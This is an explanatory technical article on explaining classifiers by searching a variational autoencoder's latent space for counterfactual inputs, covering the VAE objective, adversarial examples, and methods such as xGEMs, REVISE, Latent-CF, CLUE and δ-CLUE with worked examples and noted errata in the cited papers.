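# Explaining classifiers with the latent space of a variational autoencoder

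## What a variational autoencoder is and how it is used to explain a classifier

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data into short lists of numbers and rebuild the data from those lists. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as a way to fit a probability model to large datasets. Researchers have since also used VAEs to explain classifiers, such as a network that reads handwritten digits or a bank's system for granting loans. A classifier takes an input with perhaps thousands of entries and returns class probabilities, but a person can learn almost nothing about why from its weights. Researchers can train a VAE on the same kind of data, change the short list of numbers, rebuild an input from it, and see how the classifier's output changes.

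### The two halves and the training objective

In an autoencoder, the encoder maps an input $x$ to a short list of numbers called the latent code, $z$, and the decoder maps a code back to an input. The latent space is the space of all such codes. Unlike a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that returns a distribution over codes, $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. Its decoder likewise defines a distribution over inputs, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$. Here $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder.

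Behind this lies a simple story about where data come from. A random process first draws a code from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$, and then draws a data point given that code. In their main example, Kingma and Welling set the prior to a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Ideally one would choose $\theta$ to make the observed data as probable as possible, but computing that probability means summing over every possible code, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. Training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

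$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction term. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for $x$, and the term is large when those codes decode to something close to $x$. With a Gaussian decoder it amounts to a penalty on the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. For a single Gaussian coordinate, *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) gives it in closed form as

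$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1\right)$$

This is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, meaning the coordinate carries no information about the input. A coordinate with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ has a penalty of about 3.8, which better reconstruction must offset. The reconstruction term favours codes that are precise and far apart, while the KL term pulls them all towards one cloud around the origin. As *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, the bound is tightest when the encoder's distribution matches the true distribution of codes given the input.

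Each time an input passes through the model during training, its code is computed as $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the encoder and $\epsilon$ is newly sampled Gaussian noise. The decoder therefore has to rebuild the input from a small neighbourhood of codes around $\mu$, and the KL term packs these neighbourhoods close together. This gives reason to hope that one can move through the latent space and keep decoding sensible data, which matters for explaining a classifier.

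### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to explain automated decisions without describing the inside of the model. A person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. This is a counterfactual explanation: a changed version of an input that gets a different output, with the change kept as small as possible. To find one, they hold the classifier's weights $w$ fixed and solve

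$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the candidate, $y'$ the desired output, and $d$ a distance between inputs. The squared term pushes the classifier's output for $x'$ toward $y'$, and the distance term keeps $x'$ close to $x$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. In practice, one raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

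In their own demonstration, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam score, an earlier grade-point average and race (coded as 0 or 1). They then looked for changes to a student's data that would make the prediction average. With plain squared distance, the solver returned impossible values for race, such as 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance by how much each feature varies brought the grade-point averages back into range.

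That repair works because the table has three columns and everybody knows what they mean. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt et al., 2020) gives the example of telling people that they would have got the loan if their age had been −10. It notes that some methods rule out such advice by putting explicit constraints on the features. Nobody can write such constraints for the pixels of a photograph.

### Why changing pixels directly fails

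In images, the same search yields adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, yet the classifier gives a different and wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained them with simple arithmetic. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. In one test, a simple linear model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifts of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised its error to 99%. To a human eye, the pattern of shifts was unrelated to the difference between a 3 and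 a 7.

The counterfactual objective leads straight to such patterns. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked through the case where the classifier's score is locally linear, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$. At a suitable setting of $\lambda$, the change that takes the score to a target $s$ is

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

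With $s=0$, this is the same step as in DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack. The direction of the change depends only on the classifier's weights, so the result need not look like a digit, a face or a loan applicant.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that counterfactuals and adversarial examples come from the same optimisation problem. He distinguishes them by requiring an adversarial example to be misclassified relative to the true label and a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original. On that view, a pixel-level counterfactual may also be an adversarial example. It faithfully shows what the classifier responds to, but it is not plausible, meaning that it does not look like real data, and a reader can do very little with it.

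Wachter and colleagues already suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Researchers usually call that space the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains realistic data. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses faces as an example, since only a tiny subset of all possible grids of grey values are pictures of faces, and most of the rest are noise. It also notes that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely, with no guarantee that the region has the properties a mathematician would expect.

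The region seems to be very thin. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates from the distances between neighbouring images that MNIST handwritten digits vary in about 7 to 13 independent ways, and ImageNet photographs in about 26 to 43, although each photograph has 150,528 pixel values.

More recent work has measured the region of inputs that a classifier assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a standard ImageNet network, these inputs spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real images of a class spread over roughly 20. A region that large passes close to every image, so a search that may change any pixel will nearly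 always find a small change that reaches the target class without producing a realistic image. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they examined showed a gap of this kind.

### Moving the code instead

The remedy is to change the latent code and let the decoder produce the input. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, set the two versions of the objective side by side. In latent form it reads

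$$\min_{z'}\ \ell\big(f(g(z')),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d\big(g(z),\,g(z')\big)$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $z$ the code of the original input, $z'$ the code under search, and $\ell$ a loss that is small when the classifier gives the target output. Very little has changed from the objective of Wachter and colleagues except the thing one is allowed to vary. But that restricts the search severely. A decoder with 20 latent coordinates can alter a 784-pixel digit in at most 20 directions from any given point, and training shaped those directions on real digits. Most speckle patterns that would flip the classifier are simply not available.

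In practice the work goes as follows.

1. Train a VAE on data of the kind the classifier handles, leaving the classifier as it is.
2. Encode the input, usually taking the encoder's mean as the starting code.
3. Choose a distance, either between decoded inputs or between codes.
4. Search for a code that minimises the objective, with gradients flowing back through the classifier and the decoder, or sweep one coordinate through a range of values.
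5. Decode the new code.
6. Check the result: run the classifier on it, and compare it both with the original and with the VAE's plain reconstruction of the original, since some of the visible difference may be reconstruction error.

The survey *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of optimisation as the most common approach with VAEs. *FCx* (2026) instead trains the VAE itself so that the decoder's output is already a counterfactual, and includes the classifier's prediction in the training loss.

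Latent search is still closely related to adversarial attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that one VAE-based counterfactual method, C-CHVAE, has the same objective as a published attack that searches for natural-looking adversarial examples, provided both use the same networks and every feature is free to change. The decoder makes the candidate realistic, but the classifier can still misclassify it. Cao and colleagues point out that the search usually stops just after it crosses the classifier's boundary, so an image that the classifier now labels 6 may lack the features of a genuine 6. That image may be useful to someone who wants to know how the classifier behaves, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what makes a 6.

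### Explaining one decision or the whole classifier

A local explanation concerns a single input and consists of a changed version of that input shown next to the original. CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, gives local explanations of the classifier's uncertainty. A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour across the data. It consists of a latent direction that moves the classifier's output in a consistent way from any starting point.

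In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train some latent coordinates to have a large effect on the classifier's output, and call them causal factors. They illustrate the idea with coloured shapes. If the classifier detects colour, changing the coordinate for colour changes its output, but changing the coordinate for shape does not. The coordinates also give a local explanation, because one can look up their values for any input.

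An explanation based on a latent direction needs more evidence than one based on a single changed input, because it makes a claim about every input in the dataset. Running the classifier once is enough to check whether a changed input gets the new output, but a few attractive sweeps from hand-picked starting points are only weak evidence for a claim about a direction.

### What the method takes for granted

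All of this relies on properties that the training objective encourages but does not guarantee. A search that moves in small steps assumes that nearby codes decode to similar inputs. The noise added during training encourages this within about $\sigma$ of each encoded input. Further out, the objective does not limit how fast the decoder's output changes.

The search also passes through codes that no training input produced, and it assumes that these codes decode to realistic data. This assumption may not hold, because the distribution of the encoded data, called the aggregate posterior, can differ from the prior and leave parts of it empty. Kirilenko and colleagues warn that optimisation can also move the code outside the prior. The data themselves may also have gaps. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets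 lie on several disconnected pieces, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises the finding as one region per class, with no connection between classes. A counterfactual has to move from one class to another, and since the decoder is continuous, a path from a 3 to an 8 must pass through intermediate images, even if nobody has ever written figures like them.

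Sweeping a single coordinate also relies on each coordinate having a separate meaning, a property called disentanglement. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues base their method on independent factors that each control a different aspect of the data, and they use the standard Gaussian prior to enforce this independence. Cao and colleagues, however, argue that the codes of ordinary VAEs mix what determines the class with everything else, so trying to turn one digit into another also changes the handwriting.

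Finally, the decoder has to preserve what the classifier uses. Losing a detail of a few pixels barely increases the squared reconstruction error, so the VAE may drop it even if the classifier relies on it, as it might on a scanner mark in the corner of an X-ray. Changes in latent space then cannot reveal that detail, and the explanation would look plausible but be wrong about the classifier. Reconstruction is still a problem for current systems, many of which run a newer kind of generator inside the latent space of a ready-made VAE. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, report that such latent methods are faster than those working on pixels but often give poorer counterfactuals, partly because the VAE alters regions that should stay fixed. They estimate which part of the image matters to the classifier and paste the original pixels back everywhere else. This protects the background,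 but the decoder still generates every pixel inside the edited patch.

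## Searching the latent space for a changed input

Gradient searches through a latent space all use much the same loop, but they differ in where they start, what they minimise and when they stop. These choices determine the kind of explanation the search produces.

### xGEMs, REVISE and Latent-CF

An early version comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*. With $x_0$ for the original input, and the decoder $g$, classifier $f$ and target $y'$ as before, the search looks for the code $z$ that minimises

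$$d\big(x_0,g(z)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z)),y'\big)$$

The search starts from the encoder's code for $x_0$, follows the gradient, and stops when the classifier's label switches to $y'$. (The update rule printed in the paper adds the gradient. Anyone who implements it should subtract, because the aim is to make the objective smaller.)

The images decoded during the search can be as informative as the final one. In one of the 2018 examples, the search turned an MNIST 5 into a 7. The classifier's label changed from 5 to 8 and then to 7, although the images in between already looked like 7s to a person. Joshi and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier is biased toward 8.

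They also used the search to compare two networks that distinguish black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities. The first network had trained on all the black-haired and blond faces, the second only on black-haired men and blond women. For each face they searched for the opposite hair colour, then ran a separate gender classifier on the result. The predicted gender changed in 17% of cases with the first network and in 43% with the second. Both searches used the same VAE, so the difference must come from the hair-colour networks. The 17% is harder to interpret because most of the blond people in these photographs are women, and the VAE may have learned that link as well.

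A year later, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, used nearly the same search for recourse, meaning advice to a person whom an automated system has turned down. Ideally they would find the closest input that gets the good outcome and is also reasonably probable under the data distribution. Their method, REVISE, lets the decoder stand in for that second condition and minimises

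$$\ell\big(f(g(z)),1\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x_0,g(z)\big)$$

where 1 is the good outcome. The weight $\lambda$ has moved to the distance term, so raising it now holds the search back. REVISE also starts at the encoder's code, and it stops once the decoded input crosses the decision boundary.

A decoder does not guarantee consistent advice. In a dataset of credit-card clients, one client's largest bill over six months was 2,240 and the most recent was 2,050. REVISE recommended a largest bill of about 1,549 and a most recent bill of about 2,060, which is more than the largest. Joshi and colleagues pointed out the contradiction themselves and suggested avoiding it by searching over the inputs directly, with explicit constraints.

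In their appendix, they varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10 for a linear classifier. The average distance between the original record and the recommended one stayed between 3,607 and 3,608, while the average movement of the code grew from 0.007 to 0.48. A movement of 0.007 is tiny for a VAE code, so most of the recommended change was probably reconstruction error, meaning the difference between the record and its plain reconstruction before the search began.

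REVISE is still in use: *Counterfactual Training* (2026) employs it as one of several generators of counterfactuals.

The simplest of these searches, *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020), has no distance term. It minimises only the gap between the classifier's probability for the decoded input and a target probability $p$. With two classes, $p=0.5$ is the decision boundary. The search starts at the original input's encoding and stops when the gap falls within a set tolerance, and nothing else keeps the result near the original.

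One loan applicant had a 94.6% predicted probability of default. The search reduced this to 48.5% by raising the credit score from 589 to 656 and cutting the loan from \$22,000 to \$12,600. It also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, which is an odd way to make a loan safer. The search changed every continuous feature for each of 1,000 such applicants, and the objective does not penalize this.

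In the same experiments, a plain autoencoder worked about as well as a VAE, both on loan data and on turning images of 4s into 9s. This is probably because a search from the code of a real input to the nearest decision boundary stays close to the codes of other real inputs, so it gains little from the VAE's prior. A longer search would depend more on the prior.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

All three methods need a target class. When a classifier is uncertain between two classes, there is no obvious target, and a user may care more about why it is uncertain. CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, searches for a small change to the input that would make the classifier certain, whichever class it then predicts.

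They apply it to Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network has one setting of its weights, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over settings. To make a prediction, they draw many settings $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from this distribution (300 for MNIST, 100 for tables) and average the class probabilities:

$$\bar p_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_k(x,w_m)\qquad\qquad H=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

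Here $\bar p_k$ is the averaged probability of class $k$. $H$ is the predictive entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. It splits into two parts:

$$H_a=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p(x,w_m)\big)\qquad\qquad H_e=H-H_a$$

$H_a$ measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data themselves. $H_e$ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. Suppose there are two classes and the averaged prediction is 50/50, so that $H=\log 2\approx 0.69$. If every weight setting returns 50/50, then $H_a$ is also 0.69 and the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. The input might be a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, and more training data of the same kind would not help. If half the settings give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give the other class a probability of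 1, then $H_a$ is zero and the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The training data don't determine which class is right, but more examples like this input could.

For regression, where the output is a number, CLUE uses the standard deviation of the prediction instead. The variance splits in the same way, into the average noise the network predicts and the variation in its predictions across weight settings.

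CLUE can use any of these measures that is differentiable, but the quality of its explanation depends on the quality of the measure. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty should have grown in every direction away from the data, but it grew only vertically. A counterfactual based on that estimate would miss the horizontal gaps. For an ordinary network with a single weight setting, $H_e$ is zero by construction, so CLUE can explain only the aleatoric part.

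*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds counterfactuals from separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and finds that using epistemic uncertainty explicitly gives more plausible results than using the total. This makes sense because epistemic uncertainty should rise away from the training data, while total uncertainty can also be high within it, where classes overlap.

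### Searching over codes while measuring distance between inputs

CLUE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{H}\big(y\mid g(z)\big)+\lambda_x\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1+\lambda_y\,d_y\big(f(g(z)),f(x_0)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the chosen uncertainty measure and $g(z)$ is the decoder's mean output. The second term adds up the absolute changes in all the input features. The third compares the classifier's predictions before and after, with cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression. In the main experiments Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda_y$ to zero.

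Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) searches the latent space for a new code, but it measures distance between the decoded input and the original input, not between the two codes. The new code can therefore be far from the old one without penalty if the decoded image barely changes.

Measuring distance in input space favours small changes to the feature values. This suits tables, where each column has a meaning and a reader wants few columns to change. It suits images less well, because sliding a digit one pixel to the right alters many pixels but nothing that a reader cares about. Squared distance encourages changes spread thinly over many features, since ten changes of 0.1 give a distance of only 0.1, while one change of 1 gives a distance of 1. Absolute distance is 1 in both cases, so it does not have this bias. It still cannot make the result truly sparse, because moving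 the code usually changes many of the decoder's output features together.

A distance between codes would favour changes that are small in the latent space, such as a new hair colour on the same face. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, saw little difference between the two distances on MNIST but preferred the latent distance on celebrity faces. A later variant, δ-CLUE, puts a hard limit on latent distance.

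With $\lambda_y=0$, the prediction term drops out and the search may settle on any class, so the result shows the smallest change that would resolve the classifier's uncertainty. With a positive $\lambda_y$, the result shows what would make the classifier more certain of its current prediction.

The loss penalizes distance from $x_0$ itself rather than from its reconstruction, so it includes reconstruction error from the first step. Part of the search may therefore go toward reconstructing $x_0$ more accurately, as probably happened in REVISE.

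### Settings

Antorán and colleagues start the search at the encoder's mean, $z_0=\mu_\phi(x_0)$. They use Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.1. The search runs for 3 to 35 iterations, stopping early if, three times in a row, the loss falls by less than one hundredth of its starting value.

They explain only inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, chosen so that roughly the 20% most uncertain test inputs qualify. They set the weight $\lambda_x$ by cross-validation, aiming to make the uncertainty and distance terms similar in size.

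| Dataset | What the network predicts | Latent coordinates | $\lambda_x$ × number of inputs | Uncertainty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | law students' performance | 4 | 1.5 | standard deviation 1 |
| COMPAS | whether a defendant reoffends | 4 | 2 | entropy 0.2 |
| Wine | quality of red wine | 6 | 2.5 | standard deviation 2 |
| Credit | credit-card default | 8 | 3 | entropy 0.5 |
| MNIST | handwritten digit | 20 | 25 | entropy 0.5 |

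For a two-class problem such as Credit, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a prediction of about 80/20. The table shows each weight multiplied by the number of inputs, so for MNIST the actual $\lambda_x$ is 25/784, or about 0.032. MNIST has the largest scaled weight because many of its pixels are always black and contribute nothing to the distance.

For tabular data, they rescale every continuous feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that changes in income and age contribute comparably to the distance. They code a categorical feature as a row of zeros with a single 1. Changing the category flips two of these entries, which adds as much to the distance as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations. This weighting is a convention, and it affects the results. If a user thinks that a changed charge or a changed sex should count for more, the distance has to give that change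 more weight.

CLUE's stopping rule depends only on the loss. Unlike REVISE, which stops when the classifier changes its answer, CLUE can stop while the classifier is still uncertain about the input, so the user has to compare the final uncertainty with the threshold.

### One digit through the loop

Suppose the classifier gives a scrawled digit a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9. The prediction's entropy is 0.69, above the threshold of 0.5, so it qualifies for an explanation.

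1. The encoder maps the 784 pixels to 20 means, which become the starting code.
2. The decoder turns the code into an image. On the first pass this is the plain reconstruction, and if the VAE has too little capacity the uncertainty may vanish here, before any search.
3. The Bayesian network classifies the image with each of its 300 weight settings, averages the probabilities and computes the entropy.
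4. The program adds up the absolute pixel differences from the original scrawl, multiplies the sum by 0.032 and adds it to the entropy.
5. It computes the gradient of this total back through the network and the decoder, and Adam adjusts the 20 coordinates.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the loss stops improving or the 35 iterations run out. The decoder's last image is the explanation.

The weight limits how far the search can change a digit. This example uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and ignores reconstruction error. Closing the gap at the top of the 4, to make a clear 9, might change 15 pixels by 0.8 each, which adds a penalty of 12 × 0.032, or about 0.38. If the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.05, the reduction of 0.64 outweighs the penalty. Redrawing the digit as a 2 might change 80 pixels by the same amount, for a penalty of about 2.0, which is more than the entropy can fall. For any digit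 that starts with an entropy of 0.69, the penalty outweighs the largest possible reduction once the total change exceeds the equivalent of about 22 full pixels, since 22 × 0.032 is about 0.7. A user who wants explanations with larger changes has to lower $\lambda_x$.

The learning rate also limits how far the search can move. Adam usually moves a coordinate by no more than about 0.1 per step, so 35 steps can shift it by about 3.5 at most. This is enough to cross most of the space under a prior with standard deviation 1, but only if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

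Changing pixels directly also fails when the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues started from a digit the network was uncertain about and took a step in pixel space against the gradient of the entropy. This produced a noisy version of the digit that the network classified confidently. From the same digit, CLUE produced a clean one with its lower part repaired.

### A court record with four answers

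The loss has many local minima, and a single answer may leave out features that matter. To find other answers, Antorán and colleagues add Gaussian noise of scale 0.15 to the starting code and repeat the search. On MNIST, repeated searches from one digit often produced digits of different classes, each still resembling the original. A user can see from these results which classes the original digit lies between.

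Their table example is a record from COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. The network was uncertain about an African-American woman over 45, charged with a felony, with one prior conviction. Four searches gave these answers:

| | Age | Race | Sex | Charge | Prior convictions | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | over 45 | African-American | female | felony | 1 | no |
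| Answer 1 | over 45 | African-American | female | misdemeanour | 0 | yes |
| Answer 2 | 25–45 | African-American | male | misdemeanour | 0 | yes |
| Answer 3 | 25–45 | African-American | male | felony | 1 | yes |
| Answer 4 | 25–45 | Asian | female | felony | 1 | no |

Answers 1 and 3 are separate ways to remove the uncertainty, and answer 2 combines them. Someone who saw only answer 1 would conclude that the charge and the criminal record caused the uncertainty, but answer 3 leaves both unchanged and changes age and sex instead. The answers are useful to whoever maintains the model rather than to the defendant, who cannot choose her age or sex. They suggest checking how many older women with a felony charge are in the training data.

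The example also seems to conflict with the paper's appendix. COMPAS predictions depend almost entirely on age and prior convictions, and according to the appendix, CLUE changes only the other features, reinforcing the existing classification. But all four answers above change age, prior convictions or both. The appendix's statement may hold for most records, but it is not reliable.

### How the changes appear on screen

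CLUE's display rules are meant to hide small differences caused by imperfect reconstruction. In tables, Antorán and colleagues convert each continuous feature to its percentile in the training data and highlight it only if it moves by at least 15 percentile points. They highlight every change in a categorical feature.

For images they compute the pixel difference $\Delta x=x_{\text{CLUE}}-x_0$ and show

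$$|\Delta x|\cdot\Delta x$$

This squares the size of each difference but keeps its sign, so one colour can mark ink to add and another ink to remove. Differences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger is 81 times the smaller instead of nine times.

These rules make the picture easier to read, but they assume that small changes are noise. If the classifier responds to a faint texture, or to several columns that each move by 10 percentile points, the display will not show the cause. It is safer to run the classifier again on the original with only the highlighted changes applied. If the uncertainty does not fall, the display has left out a change that matters.

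### Where the search fails

Some restarts end at a poor solution. Antorán and colleagues report a few MNIST runs in which the entropy hardly fell, and attribute this to an unlucky starting code. The remedy is to run several restarts and discard those whose entropy stays above the threshold.

The starting point of the search matters more as the data grow more complex. The paper compares starting from the encoder's mean with starting from a code of all zeros, the centre of the prior. The results were indistinguishable on LSAT, COMPAS and Wine, while on Credit the encoder start kept the changed inputs slightly closer to the originals. The difference was large on MNIST, where searches from zero needed bigger changes to the image to remove a similar amount of uncertainty. The paper suggests that the encoder start puts the search near a minimum of the distance term, and that the entropy term is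 often too weak to move it far. Most of the image then stays unchanged. The distance term may also hold back a search that needs to go further.

In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) searched for changed versions of hand gestures recorded by radar. They first started the search from the gesture's own code, but it succeeded more often and converged faster when they started from the average code of the gesture's nearest neighbours in the target class.

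In their ablations, 81% of the results still landed in the target class after they removed the term that rewards it, presumably because the search had begun there. Removing the distance term doubled the average distance from the original. A search of this kind mostly moves from a typical member of the target class back toward the input, so it will seldom fail to change the label but may stop farther from the input than necessary. CLUE has no target class, so it would need to start from something else, such as nearby inputs about which the classifier is certain.

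When Antorán and colleagues raised $\lambda_y$ to keep the prediction the same, fewer answers changed class, but the search generally removed less uncertainty. For classification, the cross-entropy term may be the reason. If it compares the full predictions, it is smallest when the new prediction equals the old, uncertain one, which conflicts directly with the first term of the loss. Small weights did no harm, and they helped a little on LSAT, Wine and COMPAS. On MNIST, a weight of about 0.7 produced images that the network labelled correctly more often than the originals. No other dataset showed this effect.

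The most general problem is the shape of the classifier's output. Theobald and colleagues moved in a straight line between the latent codes of two digits and plotted the probability of the second digit along the way. For networks trained on pixels, the curve was flat, then very steep, then flat again, sometimes with extra bumps. They attribute this to the VAE squeezing the unrealistic images between classes into a thin layer of the latent space. A search on the flat part gets almost no gradient. When the search reaches the steep part, the probability jumps to nearly 1 and the search stops, often while the image is still a meaningless squiggle.

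In a rerun on MNIST, REVISE converged only after the distance weight was lowered to 0.001, and some of the resulting images still didn't look like any digit. Averaging the gradient over 50 networks barely helped. One such search, from a 3 to an 8, spent more than 200 steps stuck near a local optimum and then returned an unrealistic image.

Newer results are consistent with those few examples. In 2025 Cao and colleagues ran a search of this type on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with measured stroke shapes, and only 83% of the results reached the target class. Their own method, with the same VAE, reached it about 99% of the time. They attribute the gap mainly to vanishing gradients. They also note that with many classes, a path often passes through a third class, as happened with the 5 that became an 8 on its way to 7.

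CLUE probably suffers less from flat regions than REVISE does. When the classifier gives two classes similar probabilities, the input already lies on a slope of the entropy, and the search can reduce the entropy by moving toward either class. The search can still stop too soon, because the entropy is almost zero once the probability of one class nears 1, whether or not the image has become a good digit.

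Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues propose training the classifier on latent codes from the start, which gives smoother curves and faster searches. Accuracy is slightly lower. The 2024 conference version of *Clarity* reports 98% on MNIST, against 99% for a network trained on pixels. However, this method produces a new classifier, which can replace the old one but cannot explain the decisions the old one has already made.

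## Limiting the change by straight-line distance between latent codes

CLUE limits the change to the input, but other methods limit the straight-line distance between the old code and the new one, $\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2$. This distance is easy to compute, and nobody has to decide how many pounds of income equal one year of age. The VAE's training determines that, so how well the distance measures change depends on the quality of the latent space.

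### A ball around the original code

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, keep the CLUE loss $\mathcal{L}(z)$ and add a constraint:

$$\min_z\ \mathcal{L}(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-z_0\rVert_2\le\delta$$

The search may go anywhere inside a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code $z_0$. If a gradient step ends outside the ball, the program pulls the code back to the nearest point on the surface:

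$$z\leftarrow z_0+\delta\,\frac{z-z_0}{\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2}$$

The printed algorithm omits the first $z_0$, so it puts the code on a ball around the origin instead of around $z_0$. Suppose $z_0=(3,0)$, $\delta=1$ and a step moves the code to $(3,2)$. The correct projection is $(3,1)$, but the printed formula gives $(0,1)$, which is more than three units from $z_0$. The follow-up paper has the same error, so anyone who implements the method from either paper needs to add the missing term.

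One could also run the search without the distance limit and then discard results outside the ball. If the ball is small, almost no results remain, because few minima of the uncertainty lie that close to the original code.

Ley and colleagues tested the method on the eight MNIST test digits their Bayesian network was most uncertain about. They used radii from 0.5 to 3.5 and ran 100 searches per digit at each radius. Some searches started at a random distance and direction from $z_0$. Others started on the line from $z_0$ to the nearest confidently classified training digit of each class. They first minimised the uncertainty alone, since the ball already limits the change, and then added back the pixel-distance term with a weight of about 0.03.

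Larger balls gave answers with lower uncertainty and from more classes, but also changed the image more. Small balls typically contained only one class. Adding the pixel-distance term made the changes much smaller but raised the uncertainty slightly. Random starts did better than nearest-neighbour starts, although Ley and colleagues expect this could reverse in larger latent spaces, where random starts cover less of the ball.

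### Choosing the radius

When $\delta$ was small, nearly every search ended on the surface of the ball, at distance $\delta$ from the original latent code. The uncertainty was still falling there, so the user's choice of $\delta$ determined the size of the change. Such a result shows the best improvement available within that distance, but not how much change is needed to make the classifier certain.

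A radius is also meaningful only for a particular VAE. If codes follow a standard Gaussian prior with $n$ coordinates, two random codes lie about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart. That is 6.3 for the 20 coordinates of the MNIST model, so a radius of 3.5 is a little over half the distance to a typical other digit. With two coordinates the typical distance is 2, and a ball of the same radius would contain most of the codes. Consistent with this arithmetic, the follow-up experiments found that as the number of latent coordinates grew, more answers lay on the ball's surface and the search needed a larger ball.

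Ley and colleagues suggest setting the radius from the distance between $z_0$ and its nearest neighbours in each class, or showing answers at several radii. The second option is more informative because it can show, for example, that the uncertainty first drops below the threshold at a radius of 2, which a single answer at a radius of 3.5 would not show.

### Sets of different answers

Repeated searches often return near-copies of the same answer. For one uncertain digit, 100 searches found good 7s and 9s, a good 2 only late, and no 1s, 3s or 6s. Ley and colleagues took this as a sign that 100 searches were too few, but the ball may contain no confident 1, 3 or 6.

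Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, reward variety directly. Their ∇-CLUE optimises $k$ codes together:

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i)-\lambda_D\,D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

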